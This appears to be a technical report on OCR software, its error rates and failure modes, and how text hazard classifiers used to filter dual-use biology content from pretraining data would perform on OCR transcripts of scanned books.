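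According to the court, Anthropic trained two language models on different subsets of the books it had scanned, each only a fraction of the total. The company had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, some of them as scans. The case concerned copyright, so the court's order doesn't cover whether Anthropic checked the books for hazardous content.

A book scanned in this way needs no sorting, because the project transcribes every page anyway and a text classifier can run on the result. Older library scans may also have a text layer, but its quality depends on the OCR software used at the time. A developer has to decide whether to trust that text or redo the OCR with a modern program.

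## How software turns a page image into text

A developer redoing OCR on an old scan can choose between several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. One program may jumble the quantities in a recipe while another outputs a fluent sentence that isn't on the page, and either error can mislead a hazard classifier.

| Method | Examples | Inputs it can handle | Treatment of a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
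| Reading the text layer | pypdf | PDFs with a text layer | Keeps the characters, loses their arrangement |
| Classical OCR | Tesseract | Images with clear, fairly straight lines of print | Keeps most characters, loses their arrangement |
| Layout pipeline | Docling, MinerU | Page images with columns, tables and formulas | Sends it to a formula model |
| End-to-end OCR model | Nougat, olmOCR | Page images that resemble its training data | Writes it as markup |

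Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) divide current systems into finer categories in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*. They expect older and newer designs to keep coexisting because users differ in the accuracy, cost and control they need.

### Reading the text layer

*olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows how a PDF stores the paper's own title. Each letter has its own entry with a font, a size and a position. The "o" is 70.9 points (a point is 1/72 of an inch) from the left edge, and the "l" after it is 86.5 points from the edge. The entries do not mark words, paragraphs or reading order.

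To rebuild the text, the parser groups letters at the same height into a line, inserts a space wherever the gap between two letters is unusually wide, and puts the lines in order. This works well for the bread slide, which has one column. On a two-column page, a line on the left and a line on the right can be at the same height, and a simple parser may join them into "Knead for 10 minutes Wheat reached Europe".

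The characters are normally exact, because the parser copies them rather than recognising them. But it loses the structure of formulas. For example, the hydration of a dough is the weight of the water divided by the weight of the flour, here 320/500, or 64%. If the handbook prints this as a stacked fraction, the parser finds two numbers at different heights. The bar between them is a drawn line, not a character, so the transcript may read "320 500".

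### Finding lines and recognising characters

Classical OCR starts from the pixels. In the 1950s, machines compared each character's shape with stored templates, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. The best-known program today is Tesseract. Poznanski and colleagues consider its 2006 release the first high-quality open-source OCR toolkit available to the public.

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) divides the classical method into detection, segmentation and recognition. The program first finds the areas of the image that contain text, then cuts them into lines and sometimes into words or single characters. Finally, it recognises the characters in each piece and returns them, usually with their coordinates.

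Many recognisers process a whole line as one strip. A neural network moves along the strip and, for each narrow slice, scores every possible character plus a "blank". A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns the slices into text by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. Writing the blank as a hyphen, the slices for the first word of "Add 320 ml water" might come out as

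A A d d - d → Add

Without the blank, the rule would merge all the d's and return "Ad".

Every character in the output comes from a particular patch of the image, so a program of this kind can misread a word but is unlikely to invent a paragraph. This also helps with hazard screening because a developer can trace a suspicious word back to its place on the page.

The program struggles with some layouts because it treats the page as a stack of lines. Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nougat* that Tesseract handles superscripts and subscripts like the surrounding text. If a note says that dough doubling three times grows by a factor of 2³, the 2³ becomes "23". Stacked fractions are worse because their parts may land on separate lines. Tables and multi-column pages cause similar trouble because their meaning depends on position.

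### Splitting the page into blocks

Layout pipelines were designed for such pages. Docling and MinerU are open-source examples, and both return structured text rather than a plain stream of characters. Suppose a page of the baking handbook has a heading, two columns of text, a table of flours, the hydration formula and a photograph. A typical pipeline would process it in four steps:

1. A layout detector draws a box around each block and labels it as a heading, paragraph, table, formula or picture.
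2. A separate tool processes each block. OCR reads the paragraphs, a table model recovers rows and columns, and a formula model writes the formula as markup.
3. Another module works out the reading order.
4. The program assembles the results into one file, often in Markdown, a simple format that marks headings and tables with ordinary characters.

If the file has a text layer, a pipeline can take the paragraphs from it and use OCR only for the rest. *MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of MinerU as coordinating specialised models for layout, formulas and tables. Marker, a similar tool, combines an OCR engine called Surya with modules for layout and reading order.

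Developers can test and replace each part separately, but an error in an early step carries through to the end. If the layout detector misses a paragraph, the OCR tool never receives it, and no later step can restore the words.

For hazard screening, the most damaging label may be "picture", because document software often saves a picture as an image without reading the words in it. Some end-to-end models do the same. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives a prompt that asks the model for all readable text but tells it to replace charts and images with a tag containing their coordinates. A bread slide pasted into a typed handbook could then be missing from the transcript even though the developer ran OCR on the whole page. The developer could use the coordinates to crop out the picture and run OCR on it separately.

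### Nougat: one network for a whole page

An end-to-end OCR model replaces all these parts with a single neural network. Nougat, which Meta released in 2023, showed that the approach could work on dense scientific papers.

The software renders a page at 96 dots per inch, at which ten-point type is about 13 pixels high. It crops the margins, then resizes and pads the image to 896 by 672 pixels. The encoder, a network called a Swin Transformer, turns this image into a sequence of number lists that describe its parts. It divides the image into small windows and compares patches only within each window, which takes far less computation than comparing every patch with every other.

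A second network, the decoder, turns those lists into text. Blecher and colleagues used the decoder design of mBART, a multilingual language model. At each step it picks the most probable token:

next token = argmax P(token | page image, tokens written so far)

The two networks have 350 million parameters in total, and the decoder can write at most 4,096 tokens per page.

The earlier tokens help the decoder choose between "knead" and "kneed" when the print is faint. The main danger of the method is that they can also lead the decoder to continue with a plausible sentence that the page does not contain.

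#### Training on papers and their source files

Training required page images paired with correct transcripts. Blecher and colleagues got most of these pairs from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, where authors often supply the LaTeX source. LaTeX is a typesetting language in which the hydration fraction is `\frac{320}{500}`. The researchers collected 1.7 million papers and converted the source files to HTML, then to a lightweight markup.

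A source file has no page breaks, so they also had to work out which text belonged to which page. They trained a simple classifier on the PDF's text layer to assign each paragraph to a page, then matched the sentences around each break. Only about 47% of the pages matched well enough to keep.

| Source | Pages | Type of material |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 7,511,745 | Papers with LaTeX source |
| PubMed Central | 536,319 | Biomedical articles |
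| Industry Documents Library | 446,777 | Company documents with existing OCR text |

The paper gives a total of about 8.2 million pages, but these figures add up to 8.5 million. The last two sources served only for an initial round of training.

Nougat writes formulas as markup because of this training data. The target for a picture of a stacked fraction was the LaTeX command for a fraction, so the model learned to connect that layout with the command. Its decoder can also use the whole page at once, whereas a line-based recogniser receives one strip at a time and has no symbol to show that one number is above another.

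Markup can complicate the search for listed terms. A blocklist containing "H2O" would not match `H_2O` unless the developer removes the markup first.

Nearly all the training pages were created digitally and were therefore cleaner than scans, so the researchers distorted the images at random. They thickened or thinned the letters, added noise and blur, reduced greys to pure black and white, compressed the files and bent the page slightly. The model could then transcribe scanned textbooks, but noticeably less well than digital papers.

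#### Loops and page boundaries

Nougat sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of space, leaving the rest of the page untranscribed. Cardoso and colleagues explain that each repetition makes the next one more probable. Blecher and colleagues trained the model to continue after a mistake by replacing random tokens in the training text. They also wrote a detector that flags a repetition loop when the model's top scores stop varying.

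Nougat processes each page independently, so many pages can easily be run in parallel. However, it can skip or invent section numbers because it has no information about where the previous page ended. A recipe that runs over two pages comes out as two separate transcripts, and the developer has to join them before classification, or the classifier may get the ingredients without the method.

### olmOCR: adding text from the file

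Nougat was trained mainly on research papers. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wanted a model for all sorts of PDFs. Most of these have no source file to use as a transcript, so the team paid to have a stronger model write the transcripts.

The researchers sampled up to three pages from each of about 100,000 web PDFs and added pages from 5,601 scanned public-domain books. This gave 266,135 pages, about 6% of them from the books. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe all the pages, then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, an existing seven-billion-parameter VLM, to produce the same output. Any consistent patterns in GPT-4o's transcriptions, good or bad, could carry over to the smaller model.

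They also tried Google's Gemini 1.5 for the transcripts but rejected it. On many pages, Gemini returned an error because its output was too close to its training data, though these errors were rare when they tried again in early 2025. A hazard screen could have a similar problem, since a commercial model might refuse to transcribe just the pages the developer most needs to check.

#### Document anchoring

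Most PDFs are born-digital, so their files contain exact characters that a model can't use if it receives only the page image. In olmOCR, a parser extracts text blocks and the positions of text and images, and the software adds a selection of these to the prompt alongside the page image. Poznanski and colleagues call this document anchoring. In training, they limited the prompt to 6,000 characters. A typical page used about 1,000 tokens for the image and 1,800 for the anchor text.

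For the bread slide exported to PDF, the prompt might contain "Knead for 10 minutes" and its coordinates. The model can then copy the characters from the prompt instead of inferring from a few blurred pixels whether the number is 10 or 90. It can use the image to work out the order of the text, the headings and the tables.

Without anchoring, GPT-4o tended to finish incomplete sentences and to invent longer passages where the image was unclear. The researchers report that anchoring made both significantly less common, but they judged this by inspecting outputs and give no count. The reduction is plausible because the anchor text supplies evidence where the model would otherwise rely on what usually comes next.

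A pure scan has no characters to extract, so the prompt contains no text from the page and the model must rely on the pixels. Faded scans therefore provide no extracted text to guide the model, even though their pixels are the least reliable and the model is most likely to invent text when reading them.

If a scan has an old text layer, however, the anchor text is the output of an earlier OCR program, and the model may copy its mistakes. *MUDIDI*, a study of scanned dictionaries by Setiawan, Khishigsuren and colleagues (2026), raised the same concern about putting OCR text into a prompt. The researchers told their model that the text might contain errors and that the page image had priority.

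#### Retries and the fallback

olmOCR first writes the page's language, its orientation and whether it has tables, and only then the text. If it reports that the page is sideways, the software rotates the image and starts again. It also retries when the output runs on too long or doesn't fit the required format. A retry can use a different random selection of anchor text, which sometimes removes whatever caused the trouble.

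If OCR fails repeatedly, the software falls back on plain extraction from the text layer. A developer who screens scans should record which pages used the fallback, because an empty result there means OCR failed, not that the page was blank.

### What changed by late 2026

Developers still combine an image encoder with a text decoder, but they have changed how the model divides up the page, how much detail it keeps and how it learns.

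#### Layout first, then reading

Processing a whole page at full resolution takes a lot of computation, much of it on blank paper. If an encoder compares every image token with every other, doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many comparisons.

MinerU 2.5, from a Shanghai laboratory, avoids this by using one model of 1.2 billion parameters twice. The model first finds the blocks on a thumbnail of 1,036 by 1,036 pixels, then reads each block from a full-resolution crop. PaddleOCR-VL, from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a separate small network to find the blocks. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *PaddleOCR-VL* that this network also compares the blocks in pairs to predict which comes first, then tallies the results to get the reading order. A VLM with 0.9 billion parameters then reads each text block, table, formula or chart.

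GLM-OCR, released in 2026, has a similar two-step design. Li and colleagues report that it saves time by predicting several tokens at once and reading several regions in parallel. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes a model with 0.7 billion parameters that lists the elements of a page in reading order before it extracts their contents.

These systems resemble the older pipelines, but one general-purpose model replaces most of the specialised tools. Because the model reads short passages, it is less likely to get stuck repeating text or to invent it. As in the older pipelines, any block that the first step misses is never read.

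#### Compressing the page

*DeepSeek-OCR* describes a model that compresses the page as a whole. Its encoder cuts a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image into 4,096 patches, and another network reduces these to 256 tokens before the model compares them with one another, which takes a lot of computation. For very large images, such as newspaper pages, the model adds up to nine detailed tiles to the overall view.

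Most encoders pass image tokens to the decoder from left to right and top to bottom, which is the wrong order for a page with columns. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) replaces part of the encoder with a small language model that rearranges the information before the decoder generates text.

With strong compression, the decoder has to predict more of the text from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the first DeepSeek-OCR became far less accurate when the meaning of words and sentences was disrupted, while traditional pipelines lost much less accuracy. This matters for technical instructions, where an unusual name or a quantity is often both the most important item and the hardest to predict from context.

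#### Better training targets

A model trained on another model's transcripts can inherit its errors. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) avoided this for part of their training by asking Anthropic's Claude to imitate a real page in HTML, then rendering that HTML as a new image. If Claude misread a word in the original, it did no harm, because the same wrong word appeared in both the new image and its known text.

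From 2,186 such pages they created 30,381 pass-or-fail tests. A test might check that a sentence is present, that two passages come in the right order or that a table cell is to the left of another. The model transcribed each page 28 times, and each transcript received a reward equal to the share of tests it passed. The training algorithm then made the better transcripts more likely. This process, called reinforcement learning, followed ordinary fine-tuning on about 268,000 pages.

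The same project found a bug in the training of the first olmOCR. The training software had skipped all blank pages, so the model hallucinated text when it was given one. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark score, which suggests that a good score is only weak evidence that a model doesn't invent text.

Other developers have adopted similar training. Alibaba also made pages and transcripts from the same HTML to train OvisOCR2, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters (*OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, 2026). It applied reinforcement learning to a larger model and transferred the result to the small one. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues trained a model with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (*OCRia-1 Technical Report*, 2026). Their model also extracts the data in charts and keeps bold type, superscripts and subscripts. Cardoso and colleagues trained their models to prefer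 good transcripts to looping ones.

OvisOCR2 reads a whole page in one step, and in July 2026 it ranked first on a leaderboard that pipelines had dominated. By October, TeleOCR, a two-step system, ranked above it. Neither design is clearly better. The best specialised OCR models are now smaller than olmOCR.

#### Whole documents

Unlimited OCR 2, which Baidu released in October 2026, removes Nougat's one-page limit and transcribes documents of hundreds of pages in a single run. It generates each token mainly from the current page and the most recent text, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the document. It loads pages in overlapping groups to save memory. Baidu's ERNIE Team designed it partly to keep together paragraphs and tables that cross a page break (*Unlimited OCR Works 2*, 2026), which should also help a classifier that needs the whole recipe.

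The team trained it largely on transcripts from MinerU 2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL 1.6, newer versions of the two systems described above. DeepSeek-OCR's developers had also used an earlier version of MinerU to label some of their pages. So a developer who compares transcripts from two OCR models may get a less independent check than it seems, because both models may have learned the same mistakes. A classical program such as Tesseract would probably make mistakes that differ more from theirs.

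### Slides, screenshots and photographs

Most of these models were trained mainly on upright pages of paragraphs. In a sample of the web PDFs used to train olmOCR, 60% of the pages were academic and only 2% were slides. But Cui and colleagues included slides in the training data for PaddleOCR-VL.

Slides have fewer words than document pages, but the text often sits in scattered boxes, labels and arrows with no obvious reading order. Widescreen slides also fit poorly in Nougat's frame, which is taller than it is wide. A slide of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would shrink to 672 by 378 and fill only 42% of the frame, and letters 24 pixels high would end up about 8 pixels high. Models that accept images in their original proportions, such as PaddleOCR-VL's reader, avoid this loss of detail.

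A screenshot has sharp, level letters, which suit even classical OCR, but it has no text layer, so anchoring cannot help. Its resolution is also fixed. If OCR fails on a born-digital PDF page, the developer can render the page again at twice the size to get more detail, but enlarging a screenshot adds no detail.

Photographs are harder still, because the page may be tilted, curved or unevenly lit, and a photograph of a screen can show stripes. Classical line-finding depends on fairly straight text. In results collected by Li and colleagues, an older modular toolkit's score fell by more than half when the page was tilted, while the scores of newer generative models stayed fairly steady. Cutting out rectangular blocks can also fail on a curved page. Dolphin-v2, another recent system, reads digital documents block by block but reads photographed pages whole.

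In many photographs the text is on an object such as a jar, a whiteboard or a shop sign rather than on a document, and the software must find it before it can read it. The DeepSeek-OCR developers trained their model to do this with 20 million web images containing Chinese and English text, which they labelled using another OCR program.

Collections of web images also contain many pictures with no text, which a generative model may describe instead of returning nothing. Poznanski and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to describe photographs and diagrams unless it had the option to return no text, so they included that option in olmOCR's output format. Even a harmless description makes it harder for a developer to tell which words in a transcript appeared in the picture.

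## OCR error rates and kinds of error

Two transcripts with the same error rate can differ greatly in their usefulness to a hazard classifier, because one may have a few scattered wrong letters while the other is missing the only page with hazardous content. Benchmarks also count errors in different ways, so they can rank the same programs in a different order.

### Characters, words and tests

Normalised edit distance counts the same inserted, deleted and substituted characters as the CER. Many benchmarks divide the count by the length of the longer text instead of the true text, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The word error rate (WER) applies the same idea to whole words:

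WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / (words in the true text)

Suppose OCR reads "Add 320 ml water" as "Add 32O mlwater", replacing the zero with the letter O and dropping a space. Two errors in 16 characters give a normalised edit distance of 0.125. The word error rate (WER) is 75%, because "320" and "ml" are wrong and "water" is missing as a separate word, which makes three errors in four words.

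A pass rate is the share of yes-or-no tests that a transcript passes. The best-known set, olmOCR-Bench, has 7,010 tests on 1,403 pages, about five per page. Its tests are similar to those used to train olmOCR 2 and check, for instance, that a formula contains the right symbols. The transcript above would fail a strict test for "Add 320 ml water", and so would a transcript that left out the whole line.

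Edit distance and pass rate can disagree sharply. If OCR reads the right column of a page before the left, every word may be correct, but the edit distance is large because it counts the moved text as deleted and reinserted, while only tests that check reading order fail. A single wrong digit barely changes the edit distance but makes any test that needs that digit fail.

OCR tests can also count differences in formatting as errors. Rangapur and colleagues found that their model failed 440 formula tests, but 143 of those answers displayed the correct formula using different LaTeX commands. Counting them as passes would raise the model's formula score from 85.0 to 89.9. Sending the same model larger page images raised its overall score by 2.4 points, so a gap of two or three points between systems may reflect only image size.

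An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few failed pages. Suppose one program transcribes 98 pages of a 100-page baking manual perfectly and returns nothing for the other two, while another gets 2% of the characters wrong on every page. Both have an average edit distance of 0.02. The second transcript is easy to read, but the first may be missing the manual's only recipe. A developer who screens for hazards therefore needs to know how many pages failed, as well as the average.

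### Nougat's results

Nougat's 2023 results show how much accuracy depends on the type of content. Blecher and colleagues tested it on research papers from arXiv, the main source of its training data:

| Text compared with the true markup | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|
| Nougat, plain text | 0.058 |
| Nougat, mathematics | 0.128 |
| Nougat, tables | 0.211 |
| Nougat, everything | 0.071 |
| Text layer of the PDF, everything | 0.255 |

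The reference text was markup, so the text layer lost points for formulas without structure and for differences in formatting. Its poor score does not mean that a quarter of its letters were wrong, because a parser copies letters exactly. For ordinary sentences, the text layer may still be the more accurate source. Most of Nougat's errors on plain text also came from formatting and from words missing around formulas.

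The Nougat paper gives no score for old scans, which the model read less well than digital papers. In one example, it misread a nearly illegible exponent *n* as an asterisk. It handled other languages in the Latin alphabet satisfactorily, but replaced special characters with the most similar English letters. With other scripts, it immediately began repeating itself, so a page in Russian or Chinese yielded no usable transcript.

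### Scores in late 2026

Rangapur and colleagues compared nine recent systems on olmOCR-Bench, using the other developers' published figures and their own for OCRia-1. The table gives the percentage of tests passed:

| Category | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Long passages of tiny text | 93.7 | 81.4 |
| Tables | 92.9 | 84.3 |
| Formulas in old scans | 91.3 | 72.3 |
| Formulas in arXiv papers | 91.1 | 82.6 |
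| Multi-column pages | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| Old scans | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| Headers and footers | 95.8 | 19.7 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 75.2 |

Systems do worst on old scans, where even the best one, Infinity-Parser2-Pro, failed more than 40% of the tests. When Rangapur and colleagues ran it themselves at the benchmark's standard image size, it passed only 51.0% of those tests, and its overall score fell from 87.6 to 83.2. The scans' age alone can't explain these failures, since the same system passed 91.3% of the formula tests on old scans.

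The score of 19.7 for headers and footers comes from tests that reward a model for leaving them out, so a model that transcribes everything on the page does badly. A low score here matters less for hazard screening, because a few extra headers do little harm.

The other main benchmark, OmniDocBench, has 1,651 pages in its current version, 1.6. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, its overall score averages three results:

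overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + table score + formula score] / 3

The leading systems are almost tied. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.87 for TeleOCR and 96.83 for Xiaomi-OCR-0, which scored 98.50 on formulas. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives 96.74 for OvisOCR3. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports 94.76 for tables, 97.49 for formulas and a text edit distance of 0.033, which is about 66 character errors on a page of 2,000 characters.

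These high scores are weak evidence of accuracy on difficult pages. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes the previous version of OmniDocBench as testing mainly clean, digitally native pages. Version 1.6 added 296 harder pages, with nested tables and unusual layouts. According to *RankShift* (2026), a related benchmark, Real5-OmniDocBench, physically reproduces all 1,355 pages of the older version in five ways: scanned, warped, skewed, unevenly lit and photographed from a screen. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 93.19 on it, about three points below its score on version 1.6. The comparison is rough because the page sets differ, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

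Results are much worse on Wild-OmniDocBench, which uses photographed pages. Five specialised models in the Xiaomi comparison scored between 77 and 85. The overall scores of HunyuanOCR-1.5 and Logics-Parsing-v2 were within about half a point of each other, but HunyuanOCR-1.5 had a text edit distance of 0.20 and Logics-Parsing-v2 had one of 0.40. Logics-Parsing-v2 had better results on formulas and tables, which offset its higher text error in the overall score. The text score is therefore a better basis for choosing between them for hazard screening.

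Handwriting remains difficult. Rangapur and colleagues tested nine systems on handwritten French pages, and the best passed 41.2% of the tests and the worst 1.8%. Performance also varies by language. Their own model scored 0.86 to 0.90 out of 1 on tables in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but 0.70 to 0.77 on tables in Arabic, Greek and Korean.

A model that does well on an English benchmark can also do badly in another language with the same alphabet. Cardoso and colleagues tested models on 496 Brazilian Portuguese pages, some of them handwritten. They scored each model by averaging a character-level similarity with BLEU, which counts matching short runs of words. The scores were 0.82 for olmOCR 2, 0.71 for GLM-OCR and 0.20 for DeepSeek-OCR. Further training on mostly Portuguese pages raised olmOCR 2's score to 0.93.

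General-purpose models now read documents well too. On *ParseBench-2* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.7 for text and 94.1 for tables, and a Gemini 4 model scored 89.7 and 92.8. Both scored below 80 on forms.

Little evidence exists on OCR error rates for slides and screenshots. OmniDocBench includes slides, but its overall score combines them with books, newspapers and exam papers. Real5-OmniDocBench includes photographs of screens, which are harder to read than screenshots. A developer who wants to screen lecture slides would do best to transcribe a few hundred by hand and measure OCR errors against those transcripts.

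### Lost text, wrong order and endless repetition

The bread slide can illustrate the main kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Edit distance for the page |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters | "Add 32O ml watcr" | Small |
| Lost passage | Steps 3 to 5 are missing | Large |
| Wrong reading order | Step 5 comes before step 2 | Large, though every word is right |
| Endless repetition | "Knead for 10 minutes" fills the transcript | Very large |
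| Hallucinated text | A paragraph about gardening | Very large |
| Plausible substitution | "Bake for 25 minutes" instead of 35 | Tiny |

OCR often loses information in tables. Rangapur and colleagues used 25 rules to check the tables in their training data for problems including missing rows, values in the wrong column and long tables that stop early. Their finished model had an average table score of 0.84 but reproduced only 485 of 1,820 test tables (27%) perfectly, which was still the best result in their comparison. In a recipe table, a small error may separate an ingredient from its weight.

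OmniDocBench measures reading order separately, as an edit distance over the sequence of text blocks, but leaves it out of the overall score, so a system can rank high even if it sometimes puts text blocks in the wrong order. On the photographed pages, the reading-order distances of the five specialised models ranged from 0.21 to 0.28.

Endless repetition affected 1.5% of Nougat's test pages, and a larger share of documents unlike its training data. Poznanski and colleagues found that it was the most common failure of the first olmOCR. On the Portuguese pages, Cardoso and colleagues measured rates of 1.4% for olmOCR 2, 11.7% for GLM-OCR and 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR. After their preference training, two models had rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, which is two pages and one page out of 496, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

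Software can usually detect a loop, because the output runs to the length limit and repeats the same words. Loops are harder to detect when the text varies. Nougat, for example, sometimes alternated between two sentences while changing a few words, or numbered the repetitions. Retrying with more randomness in token selection often helps. If the software only deletes the repeated lines, the transcript looks clean but still lacks the rest of the page.

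### Invented passages and plausible mistakes

Hugging Face found hallucinated passages on about 0.1% of the pages it processed with the OCR model RolmOCR. They appeared on blank pages and pages that were mostly pictures. For one page with only some decorative handwriting, the model produced three paragraphs on how networks connect modern society.

All these invented passages began with the same few characters. Hugging Face searched for that opening, used a second model to check whether each matching page was blank or pictorial, and dropped the confirmed cases. The search could not find invented text that began differently, so 0.1% is best read as a minimum. Hugging Face also warns that end-to-end models can invent names, tables or whole pages in ways that are hard to detect.

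Smaller inventions are harder still to spot. When a classical OCR program cannot make out a letter, it picks the closest shape, which often produces an obvious non-word such as "Knced". An end-to-end model also uses the context, and its choice of a doubtful word works roughly like Bayes' rule:

P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right measures how well a word fits the pixels, and the second measures how likely the word is in that place. The pixels are enough to identify the word on a sharp page, but several words may fit them about equally well on a faded one, and the choice then depends on context.

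Suppose a faded recipe for dried bread says "Bake at 120 °C", an unusually low temperature. As an invented example, the model might give 120 a score of 0.6 and 220 a score of 0.4 based on the pixels, but 0.1 and 0.9 based on the context. Multiplying gives 0.06 for 120 and 0.36 for 220, so the model would assign 220 a probability of 86%. The transcript would then contain a plausible temperature in the right unit, which a spellchecker would not flag. Units can be misread in the same way, for instance millilitres as milligrams.

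This use of context usually helps, for example by correcting a smudged "Knced" to "Knead", but it also causes plausible mistakes. Rangapur and colleagues had their checking model look for some of these, including invented page numbers and printed typos that the transcription had silently corrected. The benchmark scores above don't count plausible substitutions separately, so it is hard to say how common they are.

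### Estimating quality without the true text

Benchmarks use pages with a known correct transcript. A developer with millions of old scans has no correct transcripts to compare against and has to estimate quality from the OCR output alone.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe a tool called OCRoscope, which they built for an open dataset of about two trillion tokens. It exploits the fact that software can recognise the language of a long text despite many errors, but often fails on a short, garbled phrase. OCRoscope first identifies the language of the whole document. It then moves a window of seven words through the text and checks the language of each window:

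quality = windows in the document's language / all windows

OCRoscope gave a badly scanned French newspaper from 1793 a quality score of 59%, because 41% of the text windows failed. The French National Library estimated 85% for the whole document, based on the share of validated words. OCRoscope is fast but less accurate on texts with few errors. A slower tool from the same team, OCRerrcr, marks individual words as probable errors, such as "irom" for "from".

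Hugging Face rated text extraction for FinePDFs on a scale from 0 to 3, where any garbled text means 0 and a clean extraction means 3. It had a large language model score about 300,000 samples, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores. The smaller model read only the first 2,048 tokens of a document, or the first and last 2,048 of a longer one, and kept the higher of the two scores. A book with a clean first chapter and a garbled middle could therefore pass as clean.

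Hugging Face did not use these scores to filter the final dataset. Keeping only documents that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64% of the data, and models trained on the remainder did hardly any better. A hazard screener could send low-scoring documents to a better OCR program instead of removing them.

The most detailed recent method comes from Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, who processed 983,003 volumes from Harvard Library. They used a small language model to measure how predictable each paragraph was:

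bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ P(next token | earlier tokens)

A low value means that the model predicted the text easily. The median was 1.51. The highest values came mostly from garbled text, and the lowest, 0.03, came from a paragraph that repeated "General Electric Company." over and over. The measure can therefore detect both garbled and repetitive text. Scoring nearly 1.4 billion paragraphs took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

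Unusual text, especially mathematical notation and rare languages, also gets a high value even when the OCR is perfect. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a paragraph with others in the same book instead of using one cut-off for the whole collection. A developer who deleted every paragraph with a high value could remove correctly transcribed technical passages before the hazard classifier scored them.

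None of these methods is likely to catch a plausible substitution. If an OCR model outputs a wrong temperature because it was probable, a scoring model will usually assign it a high probability too. Detecting the error requires a second source. For born-digital pages, Rangapur and colleagues compared each training transcript with the text layer. Pure scans have no text layer, so the team sent every scanned page to a larger model for correction and another check.

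Hand-checking a random sample of pages gives the most direct estimate of the error rate, but measuring rare failures takes a large sample. If 0.1% of pages contain hallucinated text, a sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Correction software can repair some errors but may add others. Langlais and colleagues trained a language model called OCRonos to fix misspellings and wrongly split or merged words. They found it generally faithful to the source, but on badly damaged text it can rewrite passages instead of correcting them, replacing obvious errors with fluent text that may be wrong. A developer who keeps the raw transcript can run the hazard classifier on both versions.

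## How text hazard classifiers work on OCR output

Developers designed current hazard filters for text that was already digital, and none seems to have published a test of these filters on OCR transcripts. An estimate of how well the filters would work on OCR transcripts has to start from how they reach a decision and how OCR noise affects similar classifiers in other fields.

### The main published filters

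O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that combines a blocklist with a neural network. To make the blocklist, they had a language model go through 15,231 papers on dual-use biology and extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. The model then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers counted each term's occurrences in the dual-use papers and in papers on general biology, and kept the term only if at least 40% of them were in the dual-use papers. This left 6,178 terms.

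The filter processes each document in three steps:

1. A word search looks for the listed terms.
2. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus without further checks.
3. Otherwise the document goes to ModernBERT, a neural network trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It takes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software cuts longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

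The word search alone had 98% recall and 58% precision, and its precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages to the test. A published sample of 100 terms helps explain the false alarms, because it includes "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", which appear in many harmless biology documents. The neural network is meant to correct these errors.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on four-choice questions about dual-use biology, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%. Models trained on filtered data scored between 29.9% and 31.0%, and their general knowledge hardly changed. The lowest score came from using the blocklist alone and removing every document with two matches, but it was less than a percentage point below the two-stage version's score.

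Chen and colleagues compared six methods, some of which are variants of one another. The last column of this table is a judgement based on each method's design, because the study included no OCR text.

| Method | Basis of the score | Likely effect of scattered OCR errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search for hazardous names | How densely listed names occur in the document | Falls with every misspelt name |
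| fastText, a very cheap classifier | Words and pairs of neighbouring words | Falls as familiar words disappear |
| Small fine-tuned language model | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Falls less, because context helps |
| Large language model with written rules | The model's judgement of the whole text | Falls least |
| Comparison of two language models | Whether a model trained on hazardous text predicts the document better than an ordinary one | Becomes less reliable, because garbled words surprise both models |

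The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the best F1 score at 0.96, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much. The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and the team chose that one. Filtering with it cut a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

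By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed roughly 60% to 67%. The models and questions differed, so this doesn't show that the blocklist approach is better.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model to check what the small model had flagged. Given the large model's F1 score, this should have helped, but it slightly raised accuracy on the hazardous questions. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the test documents, which a language model had written. Garbled transcripts of old manuals differ from those test documents even more, so the result is a warning for anyone who wants to use such a filter on scans.

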